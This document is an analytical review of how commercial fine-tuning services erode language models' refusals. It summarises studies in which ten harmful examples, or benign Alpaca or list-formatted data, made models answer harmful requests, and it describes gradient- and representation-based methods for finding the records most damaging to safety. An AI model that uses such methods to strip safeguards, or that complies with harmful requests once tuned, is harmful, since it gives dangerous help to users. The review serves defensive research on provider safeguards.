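# Fine-tuning services and the choice of base model: how customer training weakens safety behaviour

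## How a fine-tuning service works and how customer training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, so that it takes on a particular task, format or tone. Many organisations that want this lack the hardware or expertise, and for closed models they also lack access to the model itself, so they buy fine-tuning as a service. They send examples to the company that hosts the model, which trains it and runs the result for them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such customisation or had announced plans to.

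Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like crime and violence. A customer's training can weaken those refusals as a side effect, even when the customer's examples contain nothing harmful. Providers can respond in several ways, and how well these work depends partly on the model the customer starts from, and perhaps on the examples used to train that model to refuse.

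### One job from start to finish

Microsoft's guide to fine-tuning on its Foundry service, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, sets out the stages. The customer first picks a base model, which is the model its training will start from. Researchers often use that phrase for a raw model with no safety training, but on a service's menu it usually means one that already refuses. In the spring of 2026 Microsoft's menu included several OpenAI models, among them GPT-4.1, and models from other firms, such as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A provider may therefore have had no say in how the model it trains learned to refuse. Other providers offer models they built themselves. Thinking Machines, for example, put its first model, Inkling, on its fine-tuning service Tinker in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

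Next the customer uploads its data, a text file with one training record per line. Each record is a short example conversation. One of Microsoft's samples opens with a standing instruction ("Clippy is a factual chatbot that is also sarcastic"), continues with a user's question about the biggest ocean, and ends with the answer the customer wants the model to give: "The Pacific Ocean. It's not like it's a small pond or anything." The service needs at least ten records, but Microsoft says ten are too few to influence the model noticeably and recommends hundreds or thousands.

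Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could tune, describes two safety checks, one before training and one after. Software first scans the training records for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if the scan finds material above a set severity. Training then takes minutes to hours. The customer can set the number of passes through the data (epochs), the number of records used for each update (the batch size) and the size of the updates (the learning rate), or keep the defaults. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks its deployment if it gives harmful answers too often. A model that passes can be deployed on Microsoft's machines for an hourly hosting fee, and the customer's application sends it requests as it would to any other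 model.

### What the training changes

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment). Pretraining sets those weights by having the model predict large amounts of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a document, but it has no particular tendency to follow instructions or refuse them. Developers add both tendencies through alignment, which trains the pretrained model on example answers and on human judgements about which answers are better. This material includes alignment data such as harmful requests paired with refusals.

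Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind of customer training, continues the same kind of training on the customer's records. For each record, the training program computes the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer, token by token, and adjusts the weights to raise it. This minimises −Σ log p(answer | instruction, question), summed over the records. Because the sum includes only the customer's answers, training on records with no harmful requests neither rewards the model for continuing to refuse such requests nor penalises it for stopping. How much of the refusal behaviour remains depends on how the weight updates happen to affect it.

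Changing every weight for every customer is expensive, so Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A layer that multiplied its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* now computes *Wx* + *BAx*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Training changes only *B* and *A*. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows and an inner width (the "rank") of 16, they contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. *B* starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to the base model before training. The savings matter most to a company with many customers. Hu, Shen and colleagues calculate that a hundred tuned versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and 35 terabytes without it.

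Freezing the original weights does not protect the model's refusals, because its answers come from the sum of the frozen weights and the newly trained ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. After 200 LoRA updates on 1,600 records from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, the model began its reply with a plan for the robbery. When it was instead trained for just as long on mathematical word problems, it still refused.

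### The first widely cited demonstration

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to general attention. The researchers trained all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They also tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only as paying customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the only setting they could change was the number of epochs. The paper mattered to providers because GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour weakened inside a commercial service, though the researchers never held the model's weights.

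The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests as a test, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5. The harmful data in the table below consisted of harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and training on it ran for five epochs. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary instruction datasets, ran for one epoch.

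| Customer data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The "before" figures for a single model differ because each data set came with its own standing instruction, which also affects how readily a model refuses.)

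Fine-tuning on ten records undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than twenty cents, although Microsoft considers ten records too few to shift a model noticeably. In Stanford HAI's brief, the same researchers suggest that the training only removed a restraint on what the models could already do, because the tuned models answered kinds of request that appeared nowhere in the training records. That would explain why ten records were enough, since removing a restraint plausibly takes less data than teaching a skill.

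The ordinary data did less damage, but the result is more awkward because nobody would flag a question about the three primary colours. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst grade of answer to nearly a third of the harmful requests. In further runs on Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches weakened refusals more.

These figures come from older models. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning altogether. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) still finds the effect, in models that refused every request in Qi and colleagues' test before tuning. After training on a hundred benign records, the models answered more than half of the requests, even when the researchers picked the hundred records whose updates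 conflicted least with the models' safety training.

### Two kinds of customer

Some customers deliberately choose training records that will remove the safeguards, but a customer who only wants a better product can also lose them without noticing. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who turns an aligned model into an educational chatbot for high school students, trusting the model's original safety training and taking no further precautions. In their example, the training weakens the refusals without the developer realizing it, and the students get a chatbot that will produce harmful material unrelated to their lessons.

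Customers can also upload harmful examples by accident. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences, describes the typical case as a small fraction of harmful examples mixed in with benign ones, whether or not the customer intended it. A firm that uploads years of unread chat logs could easily include some.

A provider has to plan for both customers because a measure that stops one may not stop the other. Screening can in principle catch openly harmful records. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top harm score to all hundred of Qi and colleagues' harmful examples, although OpenAI's screening at the time had flagged none. A better screen would not help with Alpaca, which has no harmful records to catch. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about toxicity filters in general.

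Testing the finished model detects accidental damage, but it may not show an honest customer how to fix it. When a tuned model fails Microsoft's safety evaluation, the customer is told to "review your training data set and resubmit the job". A customer whose records are all harmless will find nothing to remove. But this customer has good reason to cooperate, and will probably keep to recommended settings, accept extra refusals in the training data, and take a warning seriously. A provider can't expect any of this from a customer who is trying to remove the refusals.

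### How researchers measure the loss

The usual measure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers must choose the requests and define what counts as an answer. Cao and colleagues draw 288 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and stop each answer at 128 tokens. Two other language models then label the answer as a refusal, a deflection (a lecture, or a safe alternative without the help requested), compliance, or incoherent text. Only compliance, as labelled by the main judge, counts towards the rate. The two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases. The label for incoherent text is useful because heavy training can damage a model generally, and a model that produces gibberish is neither refusing nor giving harmful help.

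Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only answers with the worst grade, and it uses different requests and a different judge, so 30% in one paper is not equivalent to 30% in the other. Comparing a model before and after tuning on the same test is much safer, but the results still vary considerably by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training on the same model with three random seeds, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A single run in which one base model or defence beats another by a few points is therefore very weak evidence that it is better.

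Harmful compliance also does not show whether the advice would work. A response cut off at 128 tokens is about a paragraph long, which is enough to see that the model has started to help but too short to judge how good the help is. Qi and colleagues concede that their grading concerns inappropriate content, and that a realistic assessment of harm would need experts in each field.

In most writing about chatbots, a "jailbreak" is a trick prompt, such as an elaborate role-play, that gets an unchanged model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In the fine-tuning literature, a "jailbroken" model is usually one that training has changed so that it answers plainly worded harmful requests, like the one about robbing a bank. A base model could resist trick prompts well and still lose its refusals after a few hundred training updates, so robustness to trick prompts and robustness to fine-tuning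 have to be measured separately.

Narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on, for example, insecure computer code begins to give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from weakened refusal in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

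### Where a provider can act

Nguyen and colleagues sort defences by whether they work before, during or after the customer's training. Over a whole fine-tuning job, a provider has five chances to intervene.

1. Choosing the model. The provider decides which base models to offer, and could steer a customer towards one whose refusals are likely to survive that customer's data. This adds little to the cost of a job, but the provider needs some way to tell in advance, and the alignment data behind a model's refusals may be part of the answer.
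2. Preparing the model. Before any customer arrives, the provider can train the base model so that later training dislodges its refusals less easily. It pays for this once, for all customers. The drawback, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, is that the protection is static and may not hold up against long training or high learning rates.
3. Screening the data. The provider can reject or remove harmful records before training. To do so it must inspect what customers upload, which Qi and colleagues note raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property.
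4. Changing the training. The provider can mix safety examples (harmful requests with refusals) into the customer's data, or limit how far the weights move. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca run, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate came out at around 20% instead of 31.8%. It had started at 5.5%.
5. Testing the result. A provider that also hosts the tuned model can decline to run it if it answers too many harmful requests. It can then turn the job away or attempt a repair, and Nguyen and colleagues list several methods for the latter, among them one that finds and removes the weights most responsible for harmful answers.

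## An experiment on the data that taught a model to refuse

Meta has not published the examples that taught its Llama-2 chat models to refuse, so outside researchers cannot vary them to see how they affect a model after a customer trains it further. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) therefore built their own aligned models from pretrained ones, varying only the alignment data, and then trained them further as a customer would. They report that refusals survive this training less well when the alignment data resemble the customer data. The difference is in the same direction in almost every comparison, but it is usually small, and on several of the models much of it existed before the customer training.

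### How the experiment worked

Hsiung and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B, the pretrained model behind Llama-2-7b-Chat. They taught it to follow instructions with 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of instructional chats. Using all 200,000 conversations raised the model's score only from 6.93 to 7.06 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general usefulness. The alignment data were refusals of 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety collection. In one example, the prompt is a question about how people get high on model glue, and the response is a refusal that describes the dangers and recommends addiction treatment.

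Some models got all 7,774 refusals and some got none. The rest got 5,000 or 1,000, and these were either the refusals most similar to the customer data, the least similar, or a random draw. To rank the refusals, the researchers ran every alignment example and every customer example through a version of Llama 2 that had learned to chat but not to refuse. They took the final layer's representation of the last token in each. Writing h(x) for that list of numbers, the similarity of an alignment example *a* to a customer dataset *D* with *n* examples is

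s(a) = (1/n) Σ cos(h(a), h(d)), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and the sum runs over every example *d* in *D*. The refusals with the highest scores went into the "most similar" subset and those with the lowest into the "least similar" one.

The ranking depends on the customer data, so each customer dataset needed its own pair of models. A real provider could rarely build a model around one customer and would instead have to choose among finished models, as Hsiung and colleagues go on to propose. The subsets of 1,000 refusals don't overlap, but the larger ones do. The most similar 5,000 and the least similar 5,000 of the 7,774 refusals have 2,226 in common, so comparing them will tend to understate any effect of similarity.

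The experiment used four customer datasets. Pure Bad contains a hundred harmful requests with compliant answers, taken from Qi and colleagues' study. List contains list-style records from Alpaca. Its contents are innocuous ("Give three tips for staying healthy"), but the researchers class it with the harmful tasks, presumably because earlier work had found such lists unusually damaging. The other two datasets are Alpaca itself and SAMSum, a collection of everyday chat conversations with summaries. The researchers trained for five passes over Pure Bad and List and three over Alpaca and SAMSum.

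The researchers tested with the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had written. A moderation model called BEAVER-DAM-7B labelled each answer harmful or not, and the score is the percentage labelled harmful. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which fits a test of 300 requests, where each answer counts for a third of a point. On a test of that size, a score of 44.67% means 134 harmful answers.

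### Results without extra defences

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows harmful compliance after training on the two ordinary datasets. The three columns on the right are for models aligned with 5,000 refusals.

| Model | Customer data | No refusals | All 7,774 | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
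|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 55.33% | 32.33% | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| Llama-2-7B | SAMSum | 55.67% | 29.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 49.67% | 38.00% | 52.84% | 53.33% | 48.67% |
| Llama-2-13B | SAMSum | 85.00% | 53.33% | 80.33% | 76.33% | 70.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Alpaca | 76.33% | 65.67% | 76.00% | 71.00% | 68.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAMSum | 75.00% | 71.67% | 81.67% | 79.67% | 76.67% |
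| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 78.33% | 63.00% | 65.67% | 66.33% | 62.33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAMSum | 85.00% | 52.33% | 64.67% | 63.67% | 58.33% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Alpaca | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SAMSum | 63.7% | 46.0% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 49.3% |

After Alpaca training, the Llama-2-7B model aligned with the most similar refusals gave harmful answers to 44.67% of the requests, compared with 39.67% for the model aligned with the least similar refusals. The difference is 15 answers out of 300. The gaps in the other rows range from about 2 to about 10 percentage points.

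Results on the harmful datasets are similar. With 5,000 refusals and Pure Bad as the customer data, the least similar subset did better by 4 to 8 points on every model except Llama-2-7B, where it did worse, 69.67% to 67.00%. With 1,000 refusals, the gaps vary more. The gap is a single answer for Llama-2-7B on Pure Bad, but 20 points for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum (88.33% against 68.33%), about twice the "up to 10.33%" in the paper's abstract.

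Across the five models and both subset sizes, there are 36 comparisons between the most and least similar subsets (Qwen3-0.6B has results for 5,000 refusals only). The least similar subset gave the better result in 35 of them, and the exception was Pure Bad on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 refusals. Using the least similar subset did not make the model less useful. After Alpaca training, the two Llama-2-7B models scored 6.89 and 6.78 on MT-Bench, and after SAMSum training, their summaries matched the reference summaries about equally well.

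Of the 36 comparisons, 35 lean the predicted way, but they are far from independent. They share the same test requests, the same judge and the same pool of refusals. The 1,000 most similar refusals are all among the 5,000 most similar, and each model contributes four or eight of the comparisons. If only the five models counted as separate trials, the chance of all five leaning the predicted way by luck would be 1 in 32. That is still decent evidence of some effect, but much weaker than 35 out of 36 independent trials would be.

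### Chance and a head start

If each model's 300 answers are a random sample of the answers it might give to harmful requests, the standard error of the difference between 44.67% and 39.67% is √(0.4467 × 0.5533/300 + 0.3967 × 0.6033/300), or 4.0 points. A 95% interval for the five-point gap runs from about −3 to 13 points, so this result is compatible with no effect.

The gap is bigger when the researchers add safety examples to the customer's training, using the same model and customer data. The figures are then 27.67% for the most similar subset and 17.33% for the least similar. The standard error is 3.4 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 17, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain the gap. However, this is one of the larger gaps among dozens, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true one. Because the two models answered the same requests,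 a request-by-request comparison would probably give narrower intervals for both calculations, but the published totals do not allow one.

Sampling error understates the uncertainty because it doesn't include variation between training runs, and each result appears to come from a single run. When He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the whole of Alpaca with five random seeds, harmful compliance averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If the rebuilt Llama-2-7B varies anywhere near as much, a gap of five points between two single runs means very little. The argument therefore depends on the consistency of the results across models.

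That consistency could also come from differences in safety that existed before customer training. Hsiung and colleagues say the subsets produce models that are equally safe at that stage, so any later difference must be in durability. This was true of Llama-2-7B in the runs on Pure Bad with 1,000 refusals, where all three models started between 21.33% and 21.67%. But on Llama-2-13B with 5,000 refusals, the "most similar" models started at 16.67% on average and the "least similar" ones at 10.33%. On Gemma-2-9B the figures were 15.67% and 10.33%. The table below compares these initial gaps with the gaps after customer training. Each figure is the score of the "most similar" models minus that of the "least similar" ones, in percentage points, averaged over the four customer datasets.

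| Model | Refusals | Gap before customer training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

A fair part of the apparent durability seems to come from the least similar refusals having taught refusal better in the first place. A model that starts six percentage points less safe than another and finishes five points less safe has not lost its refusals any faster. The gap shrank in three of the seven rows. Across all seven, it grew from an average of 4.9 points to 6.7, mostly because of Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 refusals. Measuring in percentage points compresses the later gaps, though, because a model that already answers 80% of harmful requests has little room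 to get worse.

One reason might be variety. The plots show the "most similar" subsets bunched in a narrow band of similarity scores and the "least similar" ones spread much more widely. A more varied set of refusals could plausibly generalise better to new harmful requests, whatever the customer's data look like. The experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, because it had no subsets that differed in similarity but were equally varied.

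If similarity weakens safety, a model aligned on a random subset should score between those aligned on the most and least similar subsets. It always does on SAMSum, but on Alpaca it did worse than the "most similar" model in six of nine comparisons, sometimes by less than a point and once by eight points.

Other results are harder to explain. After training on SAMSum, a Gemma-2-2B that had never seen a refusal scored 75.00%, 13 points better than the model with the 1,000 most similar refusals. It is hard to see why learning to refuse should leave a model worse off, and this casts doubt on Gemma-2-2B's 20-point gap on SAMSum, which at about six standard errors otherwise looks like the best evidence in the set. On Gemma-2-9B, customer training on Pure Bad left the models with 1,000 refusals at 49% to 54% and the models with 5,000 at 85% to 89%, the reverse of what happened elsewhere. That difference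 of about 35 points is several times the typical effect of similarity. The three runs at each size gave similar scores, so an unlucky seed is an unlikely cause. A difference in settings could be the cause, but the appendix that reports the figures does not include an explanation.

### More refusals against better-chosen ones

The size of the alignment set often matters more than its composition. On the two Llama-2 models, using all 7,774 refusals beat every selected subset in seven of eight cases. After SAMSum training, Llama-2-13B scored 53.33% with the full set and 70.00% with the best subset of 5,000.

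The full set consists of the 5,000 refusals least similar to the customer data plus the 2,774 most similar. Adding those 2,774 supposedly fragile refusals lowered Llama-2-7B's figure after Alpaca training from 39.67% to 32.33%, so they did not weaken safety in that case. They may have helped less than the same number of dissimilar refusals would have, but a provider with both kinds would do best to use both.

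The full set did less well on Gemma and Qwen, where it beat every subset in only three of twelve cases. On Gemma-2-2B with Pure Bad, the result was worse when the similar refusals were added, 86.33% instead of 75.00%, which is what Hsiung and colleagues would predict if similar refusals did active harm. The full set did better on ordinary customer data, where it beat every subset in seven of ten cases across the five models. For customers with harmless records, the plainest reading of these tables is that the developer should have used more alignment data.

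The researchers acknowledge that their rebuilt models may be far from commercial ones. Production alignment has several stages, and a provider may add further safeguards when it deploys the model. The rebuilt models also refuse less reliably before any customer training. Even with all 7,774 refusals, the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 answered 9% of the harmful requests and Gemma-2-2B answered 20.67%, while Llama-2-7b-Chat gave the worst grade of answer to 0.3% in Qi and colleagues' test. The two tests define a harmful answer differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If more alignment data make composition matter less, the effect could be weaker in a commercial model, though nobody can tell from models this small.

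Hsiung and colleagues name other limits. Their similarity score depends on one layer of one model, and the refusals might rank differently with another layer or prompt format. The customer data were short text instructions, with no long conversations, tool use or images. Automated judges can be biased or noisy, so the researchers ask readers to treat the judges' scores as proxies for real harm and usefulness.

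### Do both datasets change the same weights?

Hsiung and colleagues attribute their result to overlap inside the model. On their account, alignment training stores refusal in particular internal representations, and customer data that resemble the alignment data activate the same representations. Fine-tuning on the customer data then concentrates its changes on the weights that encode safety. Because the customer's examples reward useful answers and never refusals, these changes gradually overwrite the refusal behaviour.

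To test this they followed Llama-2-7B through training on Pure Bad and measured harmful compliance every five updates, for models aligned with 1,000 refusals.

| Refusals used | Before training | After 5 updates | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 21.67% | 73.33% | 77.67% | 83.33% | 82.00% |
| Random | 21.67% | 70.33% | 78.00% | 80.00% | 79.33% |
| Least similar | 21.33% | 70.33% | 75.33% | 78.00% | 79.00% |

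The researchers interpret this as faster decay in the "most similar" model. At most checkpoints, the gap is about 3 points, and the standard error of a difference at this level is a little over 3 points. The gap also doesn't seem to last, since the same two kinds of model were at 76.67% and 76.33% after the full training in the main results. All three models' refusal rates fell by about 50 points in the first five updates, and the choice of alignment data barely affected that drop.

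A clearer gap would still have provided little evidence about the mechanism, because the claim is about which weights change and the experiment measured how often the model gives harmful answers. A direct test would check whether the two datasets change the same weights. Other researchers have examined the weights, though without varying the alignment data, and their results count against several steps in the explanation.

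Examples with similar representations may not cause similar weight changes. He et al. used both measures to pick out dangerous customer data and concluded that representations do not correlate with model updates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranking by representation gave the reverse of the expected result. The hundred problems ranked most dangerous led to 18.3% harmful compliance, while the hundred ranked safest led to 47.3%. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which examples with very different surface content cause similar weight changes. The harmless-looking examples removed because their updates weakened safety included failed tool calls and plain coding tasks. A similarity score based on the model's representations could easily miss such connections.

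The idea of a distinct set of safety weights is also in dispute. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment, extracted its main directions, and found that these had no special connection with safety. Keeping only the part of a later update that lay along these directions preserved more of its effect than using random directions, but this held equally for updates that taught mathematics and updates that taught harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed these directions from an update trained on mixed data, harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. They conclude that safety is tangled up with general learning. If so, almost any customer data will disturb safety to some degree, and similarity to the alignment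 data matters less than it should if the overlap account is right.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, take the opposite view of where safety is located in the model. Their theory assumes that refusals are very sensitive to weight changes in a small set of directions, and that the customer's first updates almost entirely avoid those directions. The damage comes later, because the curvature of the customer's training objective bends the path of the weights towards them. Early in training, the distance travelled along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time, *t*². The loss of alignment grows with the square of that distance, and so with *t*⁴. The theory implies that a customer dataset can look unrelated to safety at first and still do serious damage. It also implies that overlap between datasets cannot fully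 explain why superficially similar tasks have such different effects. The proof relies on idealised assumptions, including that the model begins perfectly aligned.

The last claim is that customer training overwrites a model's alignment. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked the weights of three models during training on Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers defined a safety direction, the way the weights move when a model learns safer answers, and a danger direction, the way they move when it learns harmful ones. If customer training undid the alignment, the weights should have moved backwards along the safety direction. They barely moved along it, at most very slightly backwards, but drifted steadily along the danger direction.

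*When Safety Routing Breaks* comes to a compatible conclusion by examining the model's internal activity. After training on a hundred Alpaca records, the signal for refusing still rose through the layers of the network, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Starting the tuned model's answer with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one case and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. How easily the model recovered suggests that it had not unlearned its alignment.

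These studies did not compare alignment sets, so they do not refute the pattern in Hsiung and colleagues' results. They do suggest that, if the pattern is real, the erasure of refusals through shared weights probably doesn't explain it.

### Similarity to harmful data instead

He et al. had proposed a different account two years earlier. They asked why some harmless records weaken refusals much more than others, and answered that the more damaging ones push the weights in the same direction as openly harmful records would. Their account does not involve the model's alignment data.

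Their method uses the gradient ∇ℓ(z), which determines how training on an example *z* changes the model's weights. One small update on *z*, with learning rate η, reduces the model's error on another example *z*′ by approximately η⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. If *z*′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer, a large value means that training on *z* also teaches the model to give the harmful answer. The researchers averaged the gradients for ten harmful requests with compliant answers, then did the same for those requests with safe answers. They scored each harmless record by its gradient's inner product with the harmful average minus its inner product with the safe average. They also tried a method that required less computation, selecting records by how similar their representations were to those of the harmful examples.

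Before training, Llama-2-7b-Chat refused every harmful request in the test. After training on a hundred random Alpaca records, it answered 13.0% of the requests. It answered 66.5% after training on a hundred records chosen by gradient, and 71.0% after training on a hundred chosen by representation. The last figure is slightly higher than the 65.8% it answered after training on a hundred openly harmful records. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 9 points, so the difference between selected and random records is much larger than chance would explain.

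When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca records by closeness to harmful data alone, the bottom hundred were as damaging as the top hundred (53.1% and 46.6%). The ranking separated damaging records from safe ones only when it also counted distance from the safe answers, with the top hundred then giving 66.5% and the bottom hundred 3.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Hsiung and colleagues, whose alignment data also consist of refusals. They hold that customer data resembling refusals of harmful requests are dangerous, whereas He and colleagues hold that harmless records are safe if they push the weights the way refusals do. Both could be right only because they measure resemblance differently. Hsiung and colleagues compare representations, while He and colleagues compare weight changes, which better indicate what training does.

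Many of the records that He and colleagues picked out were lists, and others were arithmetic or unit conversions. To test whether the format itself mattered, they rewrote the answers in a hundred random Alpaca records as lists. Harmful compliance after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. One explanation they suggest is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, so a model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to begin with an apology.

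Hsiung and colleagues grouped harmless records by similarity and found that a narrow cluster of near-identical ones did more damage than those that were less alike. They considered whether these records might have been in Llama-2-7b-Chat's own training data, but a standard test gave low probabilities of that. They take the finding as a sign that similarity within the data matters. But the cluster from Alpaca consists of lists ("Suggest five strategies for self-motivation"), and the one from Dolly is full of short sorting and naming tasks, such as telling DJs from singers. These are close to the formats that He and colleagues had already found dangerous. The rewriting experiment doesn't settle whether format or similarity is responsible, because turning a hundred varied answers into lists also makes them more alike. A cluster of near-identical records in prose would be a better test.

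Later work has given He and colleagues' account mixed support. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on low-conflict Alpaca records, the hundred least similar to harmful data, still undid about half of its refusals. Harmful compliance was 52.7% after training on these records and 76.2% after training on a random hundred, so avoiding the worst records helped somewhat. However, the records were ranked only by their similarity to harmful data, which is the version of the method that He and colleagues had found unreliable.

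*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tested the full method. It ranked Alpaca and Dolly records by risk, took a thousand from each of five risk levels, and trained three models separately on each set. If the ranking worked, harmful compliance should have fallen steadily from the riskiest level to the safest. It did so in one of six cases with the gradient score and in none with representations. The paper was promoting its own scoring method, and a ranking can find the worst hundred records without sorting the other thousands correctly. Some of the failures were still severe. On Qwen3-8B, the Dolly records that the gradient score rated most dangerous led to 3.45% harmful compliance, while those it rated safest led to 15.64%.

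## A proposal to choose the base model by similarity to customer data

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider with several models on offer could compare each model's alignment data with the customer's upload and train the model whose alignment data are least similar. They found some evidence that refusals survive better when the two datasets differ, but the effect was small and uncertain. The proposal also goes beyond their experiment because it involves choosing between different models.

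### How the choice would work

For each model in a pool of aligned models, the provider computes the cosine similarity between the customer's data and the data used to teach the model to refuse. It then trains the model with the lowest score on the customer's data. In the 2025 preprint, Hsiung and colleagues also let the provider reject the job, an option that is not in the 2026 conference paper. They did not specify how high the score should be before the provider does so.

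Their diagram writes the score simply as the cosine between two datasets. The obvious way to compute it is to average over every pair of examples, as they did when ranking single refusals. With *n* alignment examples *a* and *m* customer records *c*, that gives

S = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(h(aᵢ), h(cⱼ))

where h(x) is again the model's representation of a text.

This example and its figures are invented. An online shop wants a model that summarises its customer-service chats, and uploads 5,000 chats with summaries. The provider has three models.

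| Model | Alignment data | Similarity to the shop's data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refusals that come up in the middle of long chats | 0.62 |
| B | Refusals of one-sentence questions | 0.48 |
| C | Refusals of requests for malicious computer code | 0.31 |

If model B's developer used 8,000 refusals, B's score of 0.48 is the average of 40 million cosine similarities, one for each pair of a refusal and a chat. The provider trains model C. If it offered only A and B and rejected any model scoring above 0.45, it would turn the shop away, even though the shop's chats contain nothing harmful.

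### What it costs

The comparison takes little compute. Its complexity is O(n·m·d), the product of the number of refusals, the number of customer records and the length *d* of each representation. Comparing 7,774 refusals with the 52,000 records in Alpaca involves about 400 million pairs. Hsiung and colleagues report that scoring their refusals against any one of their customer datasets took 5 to 10 minutes on a single GPU, including running the texts through the model.

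A provider can store the representations of the alignment data and reuse them for every customer, which according to the paper brings the cost of each new dataset down to about O((n + m)·d). Storage alone only saves running the refusals through the model again. What removes the pairwise comparisons is a piece of algebra. If the provider scales every representation to length 1 and averages each dataset, giving ā for the alignment data and c̄ for the customer data, then

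S = ā · c̄

and one multiplication of two lists replaces the 400 million.

The algebra also shows a weakness in the score, which depends only on each dataset's average. A few hundred customer records that closely resemble the refusals could have little effect on the average when mixed with thousands that don't, yet He and colleagues showed that a hundred well-chosen records can do serious damage.

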